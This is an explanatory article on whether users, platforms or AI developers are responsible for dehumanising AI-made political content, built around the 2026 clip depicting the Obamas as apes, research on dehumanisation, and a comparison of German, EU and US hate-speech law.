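# Who is responsible for dehumanising AI-made political content: users, platforms or developers

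## Who has a hand in an AI-made political post?

Dehumanising content portrays people as animals, vermin, disease, objects or otherwise less than human. Propagandists made it for centuries with pen and printing press. Now anyone with a phone can make it as synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that an AI system generates or alters. For each such post, a developer built the model, a user prompted it, that user or another posted the result, and a platform such as X, Facebook or Truth Social stored and spread it. People disagree about which of them should answer for the outcome. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have divided responsibility quite differently, and the companies have added their own rules.

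### Content that deceives and content that degrades

Much of the worry about synthetic content concerns deception. In October 2025, for instance, a social media account presented an AI-made video of a crowd as a "No Kings" rally in the United Kingdom, part of a series of protests against President Donald Trump. PolitiFact's fact-checkers rated the claim "Pants on Fire". Such a video does harm by making viewers believe something false, so a clear label saying that AI made it would undo much of the damage.

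Other content degrades its target without fooling anyone. In July 2025 Trump posted a video of Barack Obama under arrest, which DW's *Why does Donald Trump keep sharing AI fakes?* (2025) called "clearly fake". It could still humiliate Obama, and a label would have told viewers only what they already knew. The difference matters legally because the EU's AI Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-made image, audio or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A politician's head on a cartoon animal hardly fits that definition.

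Some AI-made posts both deceive and degrade. In November 2026 Trump shared an animated AI video of a violent White House press briefing. *Trump shares animated AI video saying "Michelle Obama is a man"* (Gibbs, 2026) traces it to an X user called @DrClownPhD. Nobody would mistake the cartoon for footage, but one of its characters states as fact that Michelle Obama is a man. This lie is degrading but not dehumanising, because it does not present her as something other than a human being. Most dehumanising content belongs with the material that degrades, because few people who draw an opponent as a rat expect anyone to believe the opponent is one.

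### The Obama clip, link by link

A 62-second video that combined a deception with a dehumanising image appeared on Trump's Truth Social account at 11:44 p.m. on 5 February 2026. For most of the video, a narrator repeated debunked claims about voting machines in the 2020 election. Near the end, the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama appeared on the bodies of apes for about two seconds while "The Lion Sleeps Tonight" played. Defenders of slavery once justified it by comparing Black people to apes.

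The ape frames came from a longer video, "President Trump: King of the Jungle", by an X user called Xerias. Briefly's *Trump's Very Own Autopen Controversy*, a summary of an article in The American Conservative, dates the video to 24 October 2025 and says it had more than a million views. Trump appears as a lion, and the other animals bow to him at the end. Hillary Clinton is a warthog, and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, is a hyena. Reporters disagree about which animal Joe Biden is. *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash* (Barrow and Boak, 2026) describes him as a primate eating a banana, whereas KTVU's *Trump deletes racist video of Obamas as apes in Truth Social post* says he is a zebra.

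Little is public about Xerias beyond their social media accounts. The Daily Beast's *Troll Who Created Trump's Racist Obama Video Was Behind Another Viral Outrage* found profiles on five platforms, including Truth Social, and a biography that reads "I meme what's trending". Xerias apparently also made an AI video that Trump had already shared in October 2025, which shows Trump flying a fighter jet and dumping what looks like excrement on protesters.

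Nobody has publicly identified the AI tool. Reuters called the ape frames "apparently AI-generated". Mediaite's *Trump Posts Video Depicting Barack and Michelle Obama as Apes* and The Daily Beast treat the use of AI as settled, but neither names a program. The only visible mark on the frames was a watermark that Mediaite linked to the X account. People could therefore trace the clip to its maker within hours, but not to the company whose model helped generate it.

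How the frames got from X into an election video is also unclear. In a fact check for Lead Stories, *Donald Trump DID Post A Video Including A Clip Portraying The Obamas*, Thompson (2026) attributes the 62-second version to PatriotNewsOutlet.com. The election footage is older and comes from a 23-minute film that opened a conference held by the election denier Mike Lindell in August 2021. YouTube had removed that film for breaking its rules, but a copy survived on another site, BitChute.

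An editor may have joined the two clips on purpose. Wichita Liberty's *Trump's Obama Ape Video*, a summary compiled with help from an AI model, records a more innocent explanation from some of Trump's defenders: someone screen-recorded the election video, and the recording ran on into the next clip. If so, a platform's autoplay function joined the clips, and nobody chose to include the Obamas. The abrupt cut fits both explanations equally well.

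Thompson and Mediaite both found the post while it was live, so its existence is not in dispute. It is less clear who posted it, and the White House gave different explanations within a day. On the morning of 6 February the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the post. She sent Thompson a link to Xerias's original, said that it showed Democrats as characters from The Lion King, and asked reporters to "stop the fake outrage". Barrow and Boak pointed out that Disney's film has no great apes in it. WYSU's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026) noted that Trump's version left out the rest of the longer video, so viewers on Truth Social saw only the Obamas and not the lion or warthog.

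The explanation changed just before noon, when an official told CNN that a staffer had "erroneously made the post". An adviser said that the president had not been aware of the video, according to Liptak, Cancryn and colleagues in *Trump won't apologize for sharing since-deleted racist video depicting Obamas as apes*. That evening Trump gave a third version, recorded in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2026). He said he had watched the first part, liked it and "gave it to the people", who he said generally look at the whole thing. He called the post a "re-Truth", Truth Social's word for a repost, "that was not done by us". Asked whether he condemned the racist part, he answered "Of course I do", but he would not apologise or fire anyone.

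These accounts are hard to reconcile. If Trump gave a staffer the video to post, the staffer did not post it in error, though they may not have watched it to the end. Trump also said that the post came down "as soon as we found out about it", but Leavitt's email shows that the press office knew of the ape frames, and had found their source, hours before the deletion. A month later the Calgary Journal (2026) found no public record of who had reviewed or approved the video, or why it stayed up for nearly 12 hours. CNN's sources said that Trump often posts late at night himself, and that a few aides, including Natalie Harp and Dan Scavino, can also use the account.

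The White House took the post down around midday, under pressure from its own party. Senator Tim Scott, the only Black Republican in the Senate, had called the clip "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House", and two more Republican senators had publicly asked for an apology minutes before the post was deleted. No regulator or court had intervened, and none of this coverage mentions any action by Truth Social's moderators. The deletion removed only one copy, as other users had already saved the post in the Internet Archive and put an excerpt on X. Xerias published a new version on X the same day, captioned "Meme them until they cry", the Latin Times reported.

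### What each party could have known and stopped

| Party | In the Obama case | What it could have known | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unidentified | The prompt and the output, if the model ran on its servers | The making of the clip with its own tool |
| User who made the video | Xerias | Whom the apes were meant to be, and why | The whole chain |
| Users who edited or reposted it | An unidentified editor; whoever ran Trump's account | Every frame, after about a minute's viewing | The clip's arrival before a much larger public |
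| Platform | X, then Truth Social | Whatever users reported, filters flagged or the news covered | The spread on its own service |

How much the developer could have known depends on how Xerias worked. Reporters describe the Obamas' faces as superimposed on the apes. If Xerias asked a model for the two Obamas as apes, the request itself revealed the intent, and a filter that looks for real politicians alongside animals could have blocked it. If Xerias asked only for dancing apes and added the faces in ordinary editing software, the developer received a harmless request. If the model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files and run it, the developer received no request. Without the name of the tool, nobody can tell which of these happened or whether a stricter developer would have made a difference.

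The maker knew the most and had the least to lose. Xerias called the video satire, and the new version appeared after the outcry, when it was clear what many people understood the image to mean.

The people who ran Trump's account are a harder case because their defence is that they didn't know what the clip contained. It had been on X for more than three months, so they could not have prevented its creation, but they could have watched the 62-second video before sharing it with the president's followers. Trump says somebody failed to do so. That would be a defence under a rule that punishes only people who knew what they were sharing, but it would come close to admitting fault under a rule that punishes carelessness. American law also gives special protection to people who pass on what others have made.

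X and Truth Social could each have removed the clip, labelled it or shown it to fewer people, but only on their own service. They would also have had trouble telling the insult from criticism of it, because the excerpt that an X user posted to expose Trump's post contained the same frames. Software that deleted every match would have deleted the criticism too.

One company or person can have more than one role in an AI-made post. X belongs to the same corporate group as xAI, which develops the AI model Grok, and users can prompt Grok inside X and publish the picture there. The group then holds the prompt, the output and the figures on how far the post spread. A separate developer and platform would each hold only some of this information. None of the coverage connects Grok with Xerias's video. Trump, whose account carried the clip on Truth Social, also controlled the platform as majority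 owner of its parent company.

### Liability, regulatory duties and contract

"Responsible" may mean different things when applied to these parties. It may mean that a party is liable to a victim, who can ask a court to order it to pay or to stop. This requires a wrong that the law recognises. When Trump shared the fighter-jet video, the singer Kenny Loggins demanded its removal because it used his recording of "Danger Zone" without permission, which is a familiar kind of complaint. The Obamas would have had a harder time finding a legal claim against being depicted as apes, because nobody had presented the depiction as fact.

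A company can also owe duties to a regulator. It may have to label AI output, for example, or assess and reduce the risks its service creates. The regulator can fine the company for neglecting these duties even if no particular person has suffered. It looks mostly at how the company runs its systems rather than at individual posts. Fines go into public funds, so the person in the picture gets nothing directly.

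Contract terms bind a company and its users. If a user breaks them, the company may refuse a prompt, delete a post or close an account. The target of the post can complain but is not a party to the contract and usually cannot force the company to act. The president was Truth Social's majority owner, so its moderators would have had to enforce the rules against the owner of their own company.

The AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024, places duties on developers, which it calls providers, and on deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority for anything but personal, non-professional purposes. Public authorities enforce the Act, which regulates AI-made media mainly through marking and disclosure requirements.

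The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, governs how platforms handle illegal content and complaints about it. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks to society, such as risks to elections or fundamental rights.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms and users immunity, regardless of fault, from claims that treat them as the publisher of content someone else supplied. Lawyers disagree about whether it protects a company from claims over its own model's output.

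Usage policies are the terms on which an AI developer or a platform lets people use its product, and many forbid harassment or hateful content. The company writes and interprets these policies and decides when to enforce them.

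## What harm does dehumanising content do?

To win compensation, a claimant normally has to prove that they were harmed and that the defendant caused the harm. Both are hard to prove for dehumanising content. Psychologists have good evidence that people who regard a group as less than human also tend to support harsh treatment of it, but much less evidence about how any one picture affects the people who see it.

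### Two ways of denying humanity

The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two forms of dehumanisation in his review *Dehumanization* (2006). The animalistic form, seen in the clip depicting the Obamas as apes, likens people to animals by denying them traits that set humans apart, such as civility and refinement. The mechanistic form likens people to objects or robots by denying them traits basic to human nature, such as warmth and emotion, even if animals share those traits.

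Either form of dehumanisation can make people less willing to help. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) describes research in which Italians denied uniquely human traits to Haitians and basic human traits to Japanese people. In both cases, the denial predicted less willingness to help that country's earthquake victims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "harms-based" approach, on which dehumanising someone means treating them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity. On that view, the ape picture could wrong the Obamas even if no viewer thought or acted differently because of it. A claimant seeking damages, however, usually has to show a more tangible harm.

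### What the ascent scale measures

Haslam's two forms are usually measured indirectly, by asking which traits a group has. Kteily and colleagues measured open dehumanisation, in which people say outright that others are less human. They showed participants the familiar picture of human evolution, with five silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. Participants used a slider to rate how "evolved" they considered the average member of each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers then subtracted the score for the other group from the score for the participant's own. An American who put Americans at 95 and Arabs at 80 would have a dehumanisation score of 15 for Arabs.

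The table gives average scores from four of their samples. The Israeli figure comes from a later survey, *The enemy as animal*, which used the same scale.

| Who gave the ratings | Group rated | Points below the raters' own group |
|---|---|---|
| 172 Americans | Arabs | 10.6 |
| The same 172 Americans | Muslims | 14.0 |
| 345 Americans, 11 to 16 days after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 | Arabs | 15.6 |
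| 128 non-Muslim British citizens, days after two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013 | Muslims | 21.0 |
| 906 non-Roma Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 |
| About 510 Israelis | Palestinians | 39.8 |

In the Boston sample, people who placed Arabs lower on the ascent measure were more likely to favour drone strikes and violent counter-terrorism, including torture, and wanted to give Arabs fewer visas. They also agreed more with a message, adapted from a real tweet, that called for wiping every Muslim off the planet. With the subtler measures of dehumanisation held constant, a one standard deviation increase in dehumanisation on the ascent measure was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in agreement (standardised coefficient 0.51).

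In another study, Americans divided a 50-cent bonus between victims of the Boston bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. Those with higher ascent scores for Arabs gave a smaller share to the drone victims. In Hungary, higher ascent scores for the Roma predicted support for discriminatory policies, even after the researchers accounted for dislike of the Roma.

### Do the comparisons cause the hostility?

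These results are all correlations. Someone who already wants to bomb a country may find it convenient to think of its people as primitive. The researchers controlled for prejudice and for how threatened people felt, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Their Boston data suggest that conflict can also increase dehumanisation. On average, participants rated Arabs 10.8 points below Americans two months before the bombing, 15.6 points below soon after it and 10.1 points below six months later. The gap grew mainly because participants rated Americans higher, although those who blamed Islamic terrorism did rate Arabs lower.

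Better evidence that dehumanising language causes harm comes from a 1975 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, which Kteily and colleagues summarise. Participants played teachers who gave electric shocks to groups of students. They gave stronger shocks when the experimenter had earlier described the group in dehumanising terms. But the description came from the person running the experiment, which is very different from seeing a stranger's video in a social media feed. None of these studies showed participants an AI-made image, so we can't tell from them how two seconds of animated apes would affect a viewer.

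*Salience Matters* reports that a group's rating on the scale shifts with the other groups on the list. The American participants rated Arabs on a list that included Swiss people and Icelanders, while the Hungarian participants' list included homeless people. The gaps in the table can therefore be compared only loosely.

In 2021 the psychologist Harriet Over raised a deeper objection, with seven challenges to what she called the "dehumanisation hypothesis", the idea that people harm other groups partly because they see them as similar to nonhuman things. She pointed out that propagandists also call their targets criminals and traitors, which only humans can be, and that people compare their friends and heroes to animals too. Xerias's original video, for example, shows Trump as a lion. Over also argued that someone who sets out to humiliate a victim must assume the victim can feel humiliation.

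Over and her collaborators then tested the trait-based research by including undesirable human traits as well as desirable ones (Enock, Flavell and colleagues, 2021). Participants attributed fewer of the good traits and more of the bad ones to other groups, which looks like ordinary dislike rather than a denial of humanity.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called Over's account of their field a straw man that ignored much of the evidence. They hold that people can see a group as less human to varying degrees, so a propagandist who calls someone both a rat and a traitor does not contradict the theory. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, were more sympathetic, finding her suggestions for research useful but her objections exaggerated. Kteily and Landry discussed the sceptics' arguments again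 in a 2022 review, which also describes newer research on groups that people still openly liken to animals.

The dispute is mostly about mechanism, since nobody in it denies that animal insults often accompany cruelty. But it matters for drafting rules, because if Over is right, a ban on showing people as vermin would miss posts that may do just as much damage by presenting the same group as rapists or invaders.

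### AI in the 2026 midterm advertisements

The best counts of AI-made political content cover paid advertising in the United States. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, had found 33 made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. The count rose to at least 164 by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026) and to 220 by 11 October, with at least $137 million spent on the ads (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

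Total spending on AI-generated advertisements had reached $187 million by the time of Deck's post-election report, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Spending on all political advertisements had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated ones still accounted for less than 3%.

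The true share is probably higher. The Wesleyan team finds AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for visible signs in the advertisements it already tracks. These methods catch crude fakes more easily than subtle editing. Michael Franz, the project's co-director, said in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the count "most certainly understates" the spending, because federal law and many states do not require labels. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

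Most of these are attack advertisements, and they are not dehumanising. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to place opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. One Maine advertisement falsely showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but it depicted both men as human beings.

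One arguable exception is an AI-made video of Wesley Hunt as a "show dog", which his fellow Texas Republican, Senator John Cornyn, posted on 21 January 2026 with no disclosure (The Texas Tribune, 2026). It is arguable because "show dog" is also a stock insult for a politician who prefers being seen to doing the work.

No one knows how well the advertisements worked, either. In September, Brumfiel (2026) found in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether they would bring out voters. A count of paid advertising also leaves out posts like the Obama clip, which Trump's account spread for free.

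### AI images of Muslims in India

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) looks more directly at degrading images. It analyses 1,326 AI-made posts targeting Muslims that 297 public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram published between May 2023 and May 2025. Few appeared before mid-2024, and the number then rose sharply as image tools became easier to use.

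Some of the images fit the strictest definition of dehumanising content, such as those that showed Muslims as snakes in skullcaps. Others sexualised Muslim women, promoted conspiracy theories or made violence look attractive. Some used the soft style of Studio Ghibli's animated films, which the researchers thought made violent material seem palatable and even funny to younger audiences.

The researchers chose the accounts because they regularly posted hateful content and had large followings. The study therefore shows what such accounts do with AI, but not how common the images are across Indian social media. Of the 27.3 million "engagements" it counted, about 24.5 million were views and the other 2.8 million were likes, comments and shares. A view shows that a post reached a screen, not what the person thought of it.

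Political parties make such material too. In September 2025 the Assam branch of the BJP, India's governing party, posted an AI-made video that showed the state overrun by Muslims if the party lost power. The video portrays Muslims as recognisably human but frightening as a population that takes over. It is the kind of propaganda Over had in mind, which is hostile to a whole group without comparing its members to animals.

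### Why lawsuits fit this harm badly

Sometimes a degrading AI video has an obvious victim, who can at least say which video harmed them. In a story about AI videos aimed at Muslim women in India, Al Jazeera reports that Samreen Ayoub, a freelance model from Indian-administered Kashmir, was stunned by a clip a friend had found on Instagram.

A cartoon of a snake in a skullcap doesn't depict any particular one of India's roughly 200 million Muslims. If a court let them all sue, a single cartoon could lead to millions of claims, but if it let none of them sue, the maker would face no claim at all. The Obama clip raises a similar problem. It draws on a slur against all Black people but shows only the Obamas, so if they decide not to sue, nobody else has an obvious case.

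The harm also builds up over many posts, which makes it hard to prove who caused it. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The 509 posts on X in the Indian study averaged about 47,000 views each. If together they made some viewers more hostile to Muslims, each account holder could truthfully say that their own post made no difference, because those viewers would still have seen plenty of others. A developer whose tool made a few dozen of the images could say the same.

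If violence follows, the claimant would also have to prove that the attacker saw the images and acted because of them. The ascent studies measure attitudes, not violent acts. They can show that people who dehumanise a group are on average more willing to support violence against it, but that is weak evidence of why one person attacked another.

Courts often find it hard to put a monetary value on these losses. People may feel ashamed or afraid, or avoid public life, without a medical bill or a lost job as evidence. Product liability law in particular developed around physical injury and damaged property.

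A user who reports a post to a platform avoids all these problems of proof, because they only have to point to the rule it breaks, without showing who suffered or how. Yet the platforms had removed only one of the 187 posts reported in the Indian study by the time it was published.

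## When is the person who makes or shares it liable?

Criminal law avoids some of the problems of proof that defeat claims for damages. A prosecutor has to prove what someone published and what they intended, but not that a viewer turned violent or a victim lost money. Courts have long punished people who write or hand out hateful leaflets, and they can treat users who make or post AI videos the same way.

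Governments often start with the user when they regulate online content. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) coded 409 laws, drafts and policies from around the world on false or harmful online information. Of these, 277 target people who create it, 185 target people who knowingly share it, and 219 target platforms. Only 69 apply to people who share it carelessly.

A user is liable only if the content is unlawful. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general ban on portraying people as less than human. European states punish such portrayals when they amount to incitement to hatred against certain groups, while nearly all of them are legal in the United States.

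### Incitement to hatred in European law

The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires EU member states, at a minimum, to make it a crime to intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. The offence includes distributing "tracts, pictures or other material", so it covers AI-made videos as well as printed cartoons. The maximum sentence must be at least one to three years in prison.

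Political opinion is not on that list, so a member state doesn't have to punish a video that shows a rival party's voters as cockroaches. Governments may also limit the offence to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order, and the decision doesn't change their duty to respect free expression.

Parliament adopted Germany's version, section 130 of the *Criminal Code*, in 1960 after a series of antisemitic incidents. According to Hoven and Witting's *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung* (2024), legislators protected "sections of the population" in general because they did not want to appear to give Jews special treatment. BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* explains that the Framework Decision later required Germany to cover attacks on individual members of a group as well.

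Subsection 1 applies to anyone who acts "in a manner suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace" and either

- incites hatred, or calls for violent or arbitrary measures, against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person because they belong to one; or
- violates the human dignity of such people by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming them because of that membership.

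The sentence is three months to five years in prison. Subsection 2 applies to people who spread such content, whoever made it, and carries up to three years or a fine. It has no public-peace requirement. It also covers producing the content in order to publish it, so a maker can commit the offence before anything appears online. Exemptions for art, research, teaching and news reporting would normally protect someone who reposts a racist video to expose it.

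German law generally punishes only intentional conduct unless a provision expressly covers negligence, and section 130 does not. Someone who shared a video with no idea that it ended with a racist image would commit no offence, but someone who suspected it and shared the video anyway could be guilty.

Insulting human dignity is the element of the offence that best fits pictures of people as vermin. In *3 StR 27/18* (2018), the BGH, Germany's highest criminal court, ruled that when speech attacks human dignity, judges do not weigh that dignity against freedom of expression. Party politicians are not exempt. In *1 BvR 479/20*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, the constitutional court, left in place the conviction of a former chairman of the far-right party Die Rechte, who had used a slur against the head of a Jewish community and called online for a boycott of Jewish organisations.

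The constitutional court has also limited the law. Its 2009 Wunsiedel decision, which Hoven and Witting discuss, held that the state may not punish speech merely for poisoning the intellectual climate. The speech must point towards aggression or lawbreaking, for example by lowering people's inhibitions or intimidating others. Evidence about attitudes, such as the ascent studies, would not justify a conviction by itself.

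Prosecutors apply section 130 less often than its wording suggests. Hoven and Witting read more than 300 case files from 2016 to 2021 in seven prosecutors' offices and found that many cases were dropped even though the files documented hateful content. They chose the offices for variety, so their findings don't give a national rate. They attribute the dropped cases in particular to the requirement that a post be suited to disturbing the public peace. Courts can't measure this, so they have to make a value judgement.

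Prosecutors also tend to require that the target group live in Germany. In one case, someone commented under a picture of a refugee boat, apparently off Italy, that "they" should be shot and then there would be peace. Prosecutors found no offence because the refugees were not part of the German population. Most lawyers think subsection 2 protects foreign groups too, but Hoven and Witting found that prosecutors sometimes misread it or did not consider it.

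### Féret and Sanchez

People convicted under such laws can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". Two of the court's cases concern politicians during election campaigns.

Daniel Féret chaired Belgium's National Front and sat in parliament. His party distributed leaflets with slogans such as "stop the Islamization of Belgium", which The Future of Free Speech quotes in English. It also presented non-European immigrants as inclined to crime and eager to exploit benefits. After Féret lost his parliamentary immunity, a court gave him 250 hours of community service and a ten-month suspended prison sentence, according to the human-rights guide Inimõigustegiid. The court also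 barred him from standing for parliament for ten years.

In 2009 the Strasbourg court upheld the conviction by four votes to three. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the majority saw the leaflets as incitement to hatred and discrimination based on nationality or ethnic origin. According to Law and Pluralism's *Féret v. Belgium*, the court held that hate speech need not call for violence or any other crime, and that politicians have a particular duty to avoid language that might foster intolerance.

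None of the quoted slogans compares immigrants to animals, so European law can also apply to the propaganda about criminals and invaders that Harriet Over had in mind.

*Sanchez v. France* concerned comments that other people posted on a politician's public Facebook "wall". Julien Sanchez was standing for parliament in Nîmes at the time, and the comments linked Muslims with crime. One commenter deleted his remark as soon as a woman it concerned confronted him at his hairdressing salon, and he told Sanchez about the argument the same day. Other comments stayed up. Sanchez told investigators that he could not monitor the large number of comments posted every week.

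French courts convicted both the commenters and Sanchez, whom they fined. The appeal court reasoned that he had assumed responsibility for the comments by knowingly making his wall public, according to van de Kerkhof's *Sanchez v France* (2023). The Grand Chamber, the most senior panel of the European Court of Human Rights, upheld the conviction by 13 votes to 4, according to *European Court Upholds Politician's Conviction* (2023). The headnote of the court's judgment, *Sanchez v. France* (2023), refers to a "need for shared liability between all actors involved", including the host and the account holder. The judges noted that the conviction had not prevented Sanchez from becoming mayor of Beaucaire in 2014.

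The ruling allows France to punish a politician in this position but doesn't require other states to do so. It still matters for an account like Trump's, because reposting a video is a more active step than leaving a stranger's comment up. The defence that nobody watched the video to the end before reposting it would carry less weight under the French approach than under section 130.

Media Defence's *ECtHR Grand Chamber decision in Sanchez v France raises serious concerns* warns that opponents could flood a politician's page with illegal comments to get the politician prosecuted. AI tools make that easier, since one person can now produce hundreds of different hateful images in an afternoon. Media Defence, which intervened in the case, also expects some users to close their comment sections.

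### Why American law protects most of it

The First Amendment restricts private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court treated a damages award over a newspaper advertisement as an exercise of state power (Tone, 2026, *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*). An American politician who sues over a degrading video therefore faces much the same obstacle as a prosecutor would.

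*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects speech that advocates violence in general terms. Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to a rally where hooded men burned a cross and insulted Black people and Jews. He spoke there of possible "revengeance", and Ohio convicted him of advocating crime for political ends. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

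Féret's leaflets would easily pass that test. *Bad Tendencies in the ECtHR's Hate Speech Jurisprudence* compares his case to an American approach in which courts punished speech for its "bad tendency" to cause harm later. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach decades ago.

Under *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), a public figure can recover damages for emotional distress caused by published ridicule only if the publication contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. *Hustler* magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could take the advertisement as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The US Supreme Court unanimously set the award aside.

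The *Hustler* opinion defends cruel political cartoons, including an early one that drew George Washington as an ass. Under the ruling, an insulting picture carries less legal risk for its maker if it is too absurd to believe. A claim by the Obamas for emotional distress over the ape clip would therefore almost certainly fail.

*R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) prevents legislators from solving the problem with a narrower law. Teenagers had burned a makeshift cross in the fenced yard of a Black family. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. All nine justices agreed that the ordinance was invalid, though for different reasons. The majority held that even when the state may ban a type of insult, it cannot ban only those on subjects it disfavours. A law against showing people as animals because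 of their race would face the same objection. The city could still have prosecuted the teenagers for trespass or arson.

States have also had trouble with rules aimed at deception. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge ruled against California's restrictions on election deepfakes. Threats, defamation and speech that is part of another crime remain punishable, but little dehumanising political content fits these categories.

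### One video under both systems

Suppose a party activist asks an AI tool for a video of rats in headscarves pouring out of a mosque. The activist adds the caption "Time for pest control" and posts it publicly during a local election. A candidate then shares it with a laughing emoji.

In Germany, the activist has probably committed an offence under section 130. Muslims are a religious group with millions of members in the country, portraying them as rats attacks their dignity, and a court could read the caption as a call for violence. The candidate has spread the content, and if a court found that the candidate had also adopted its message, it could apply the heavier penalties of subsection 1. Both might plead satire, and a prosecutor might drop the case over the public-peace test. Labelling the video as AI-made, which the AI Act may require, would not change the outcome.

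In the United States, neither the video's maker nor the candidate who reposted it has broken the law. The caption names no time or place, so it doesn't incite imminent violence, and the video makes no factual claim about an identifiable person. Section 230 would also give the candidate a defence, because someone else made the video.

Small changes to the post matter a great deal in Germany, but in the United States only the last one below does.

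| Version of the video | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rats leave a mosque: "Time for pest control" | Probably incitement under section 130 | Lawful |
| The rats wear a rival party's badges | Doubtful: a court would have to treat the party's supporters as a "section of the population" | Lawful |
| One rat has the face of a named mayor, mocked for her policies | Possibly a criminal insult, which a court would weigh against satire | Lawful |
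| The caption gives the address of a mosque and tells followers to burn it down tonight | Criminal | Probably criminal, if followers are likely to act |

### The case for stopping at the user

The best argument for holding the user liable is that only the user has the intent. A video of rats leaving a mosque could come from a bigot, a satirist mocking bigots or a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda. The developer's system produces the same video for all three, and the law can distinguish them only by what each person meant to do with it. In the ape case, Xerias chose the Obamas and the animals.

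Tone, who writes for the American free-speech group FIRE, adds that developers cannot review each output as a newspaper checks its articles, and that they would block whole subjects if courts held them liable for what users did. He also notes that the Supreme Court rejected claims against Twitter by the families of terrorism victims because the claims rested on the company's passivity rather than on any help it gave the attackers. European criminal law has a similar requirement. Section 130 covers someone who supplies hateful content in order to help another person spread it, but a company that answers millions of requests automatically will rarely have that purpose.

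The argument is weaker when the request to the developer's system reveals the video's purpose, as in "make Muslims look like vermin so people will want them gone." Tone accepts that repeated warnings could help show that a developer should have foreseen misuse. He still doubts that courts should impose a duty on developers to prevent it, though most of his examples concern bad advice rather than hateful pictures.

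### Users the law cannot easily reach

Anonymity is the most obvious obstacle. Nobody has publicly named the person behind Xerias's accounts. In Germany the limitation period for section 130 is normally five years from the offence, even if the police don't know whom to charge. A 2026 draft act against digital violence (*Gesetz gegen digitale Gewalt*) covers section 130 and insult offences committed through online services. Section 130 doesn't cover hateful images that stay within a small closed chat, according to a Bundestag paper on chat groups among public officials.

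Makers abroad are even harder to punish. The Framework Decision requires a member state to claim jurisdiction if the offender was in its territory or if the material was stored on a server there. A maker in Texas who posts on an American server meets neither condition. Germany extends the offence of spreading hateful content to people who post from abroad, but only if the public in Germany can see the content and the person is German or mainly based there. The United States would not normally extradite someone for speech that is lawful there.

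A maker's lack of money matters more to victims than to prosecutors. German courts set fines in daily rates based on income, so they can punish a student as well as a millionaire, but a target who wins damages from the student may collect nothing. Investigators may also face a large number of accounts. The study of anti-Muslim AI images in India involved 297, each of which would need its own investigation. Germany has no reliable national figures on section 130 cases or the house searches they lead to, according to *Meinungsfreiheit schützen* (Peterka, Brandner and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary motion from the far-right AfD. The party has an obvious interest in weakening the law, but better figures would also help the law's defenders.

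Office-holders have legal protection that other users lack. In Germany, if a lawmaker's immunity blocks a prosecution, the limitation period stops running once the authorities know of the offence and who committed it, so immunity delays the case but does not end it. A conviction need not end a career, as Sanchez's election showed. According to the Bundestag's *Entzug des passiven Wahlrechts*, current German rules automatically bar people from standing for election for five years only if they are sentenced to at least a year for a serious crime. Section 130 offences do not count as serious crimes because their minimum sentence is too low.

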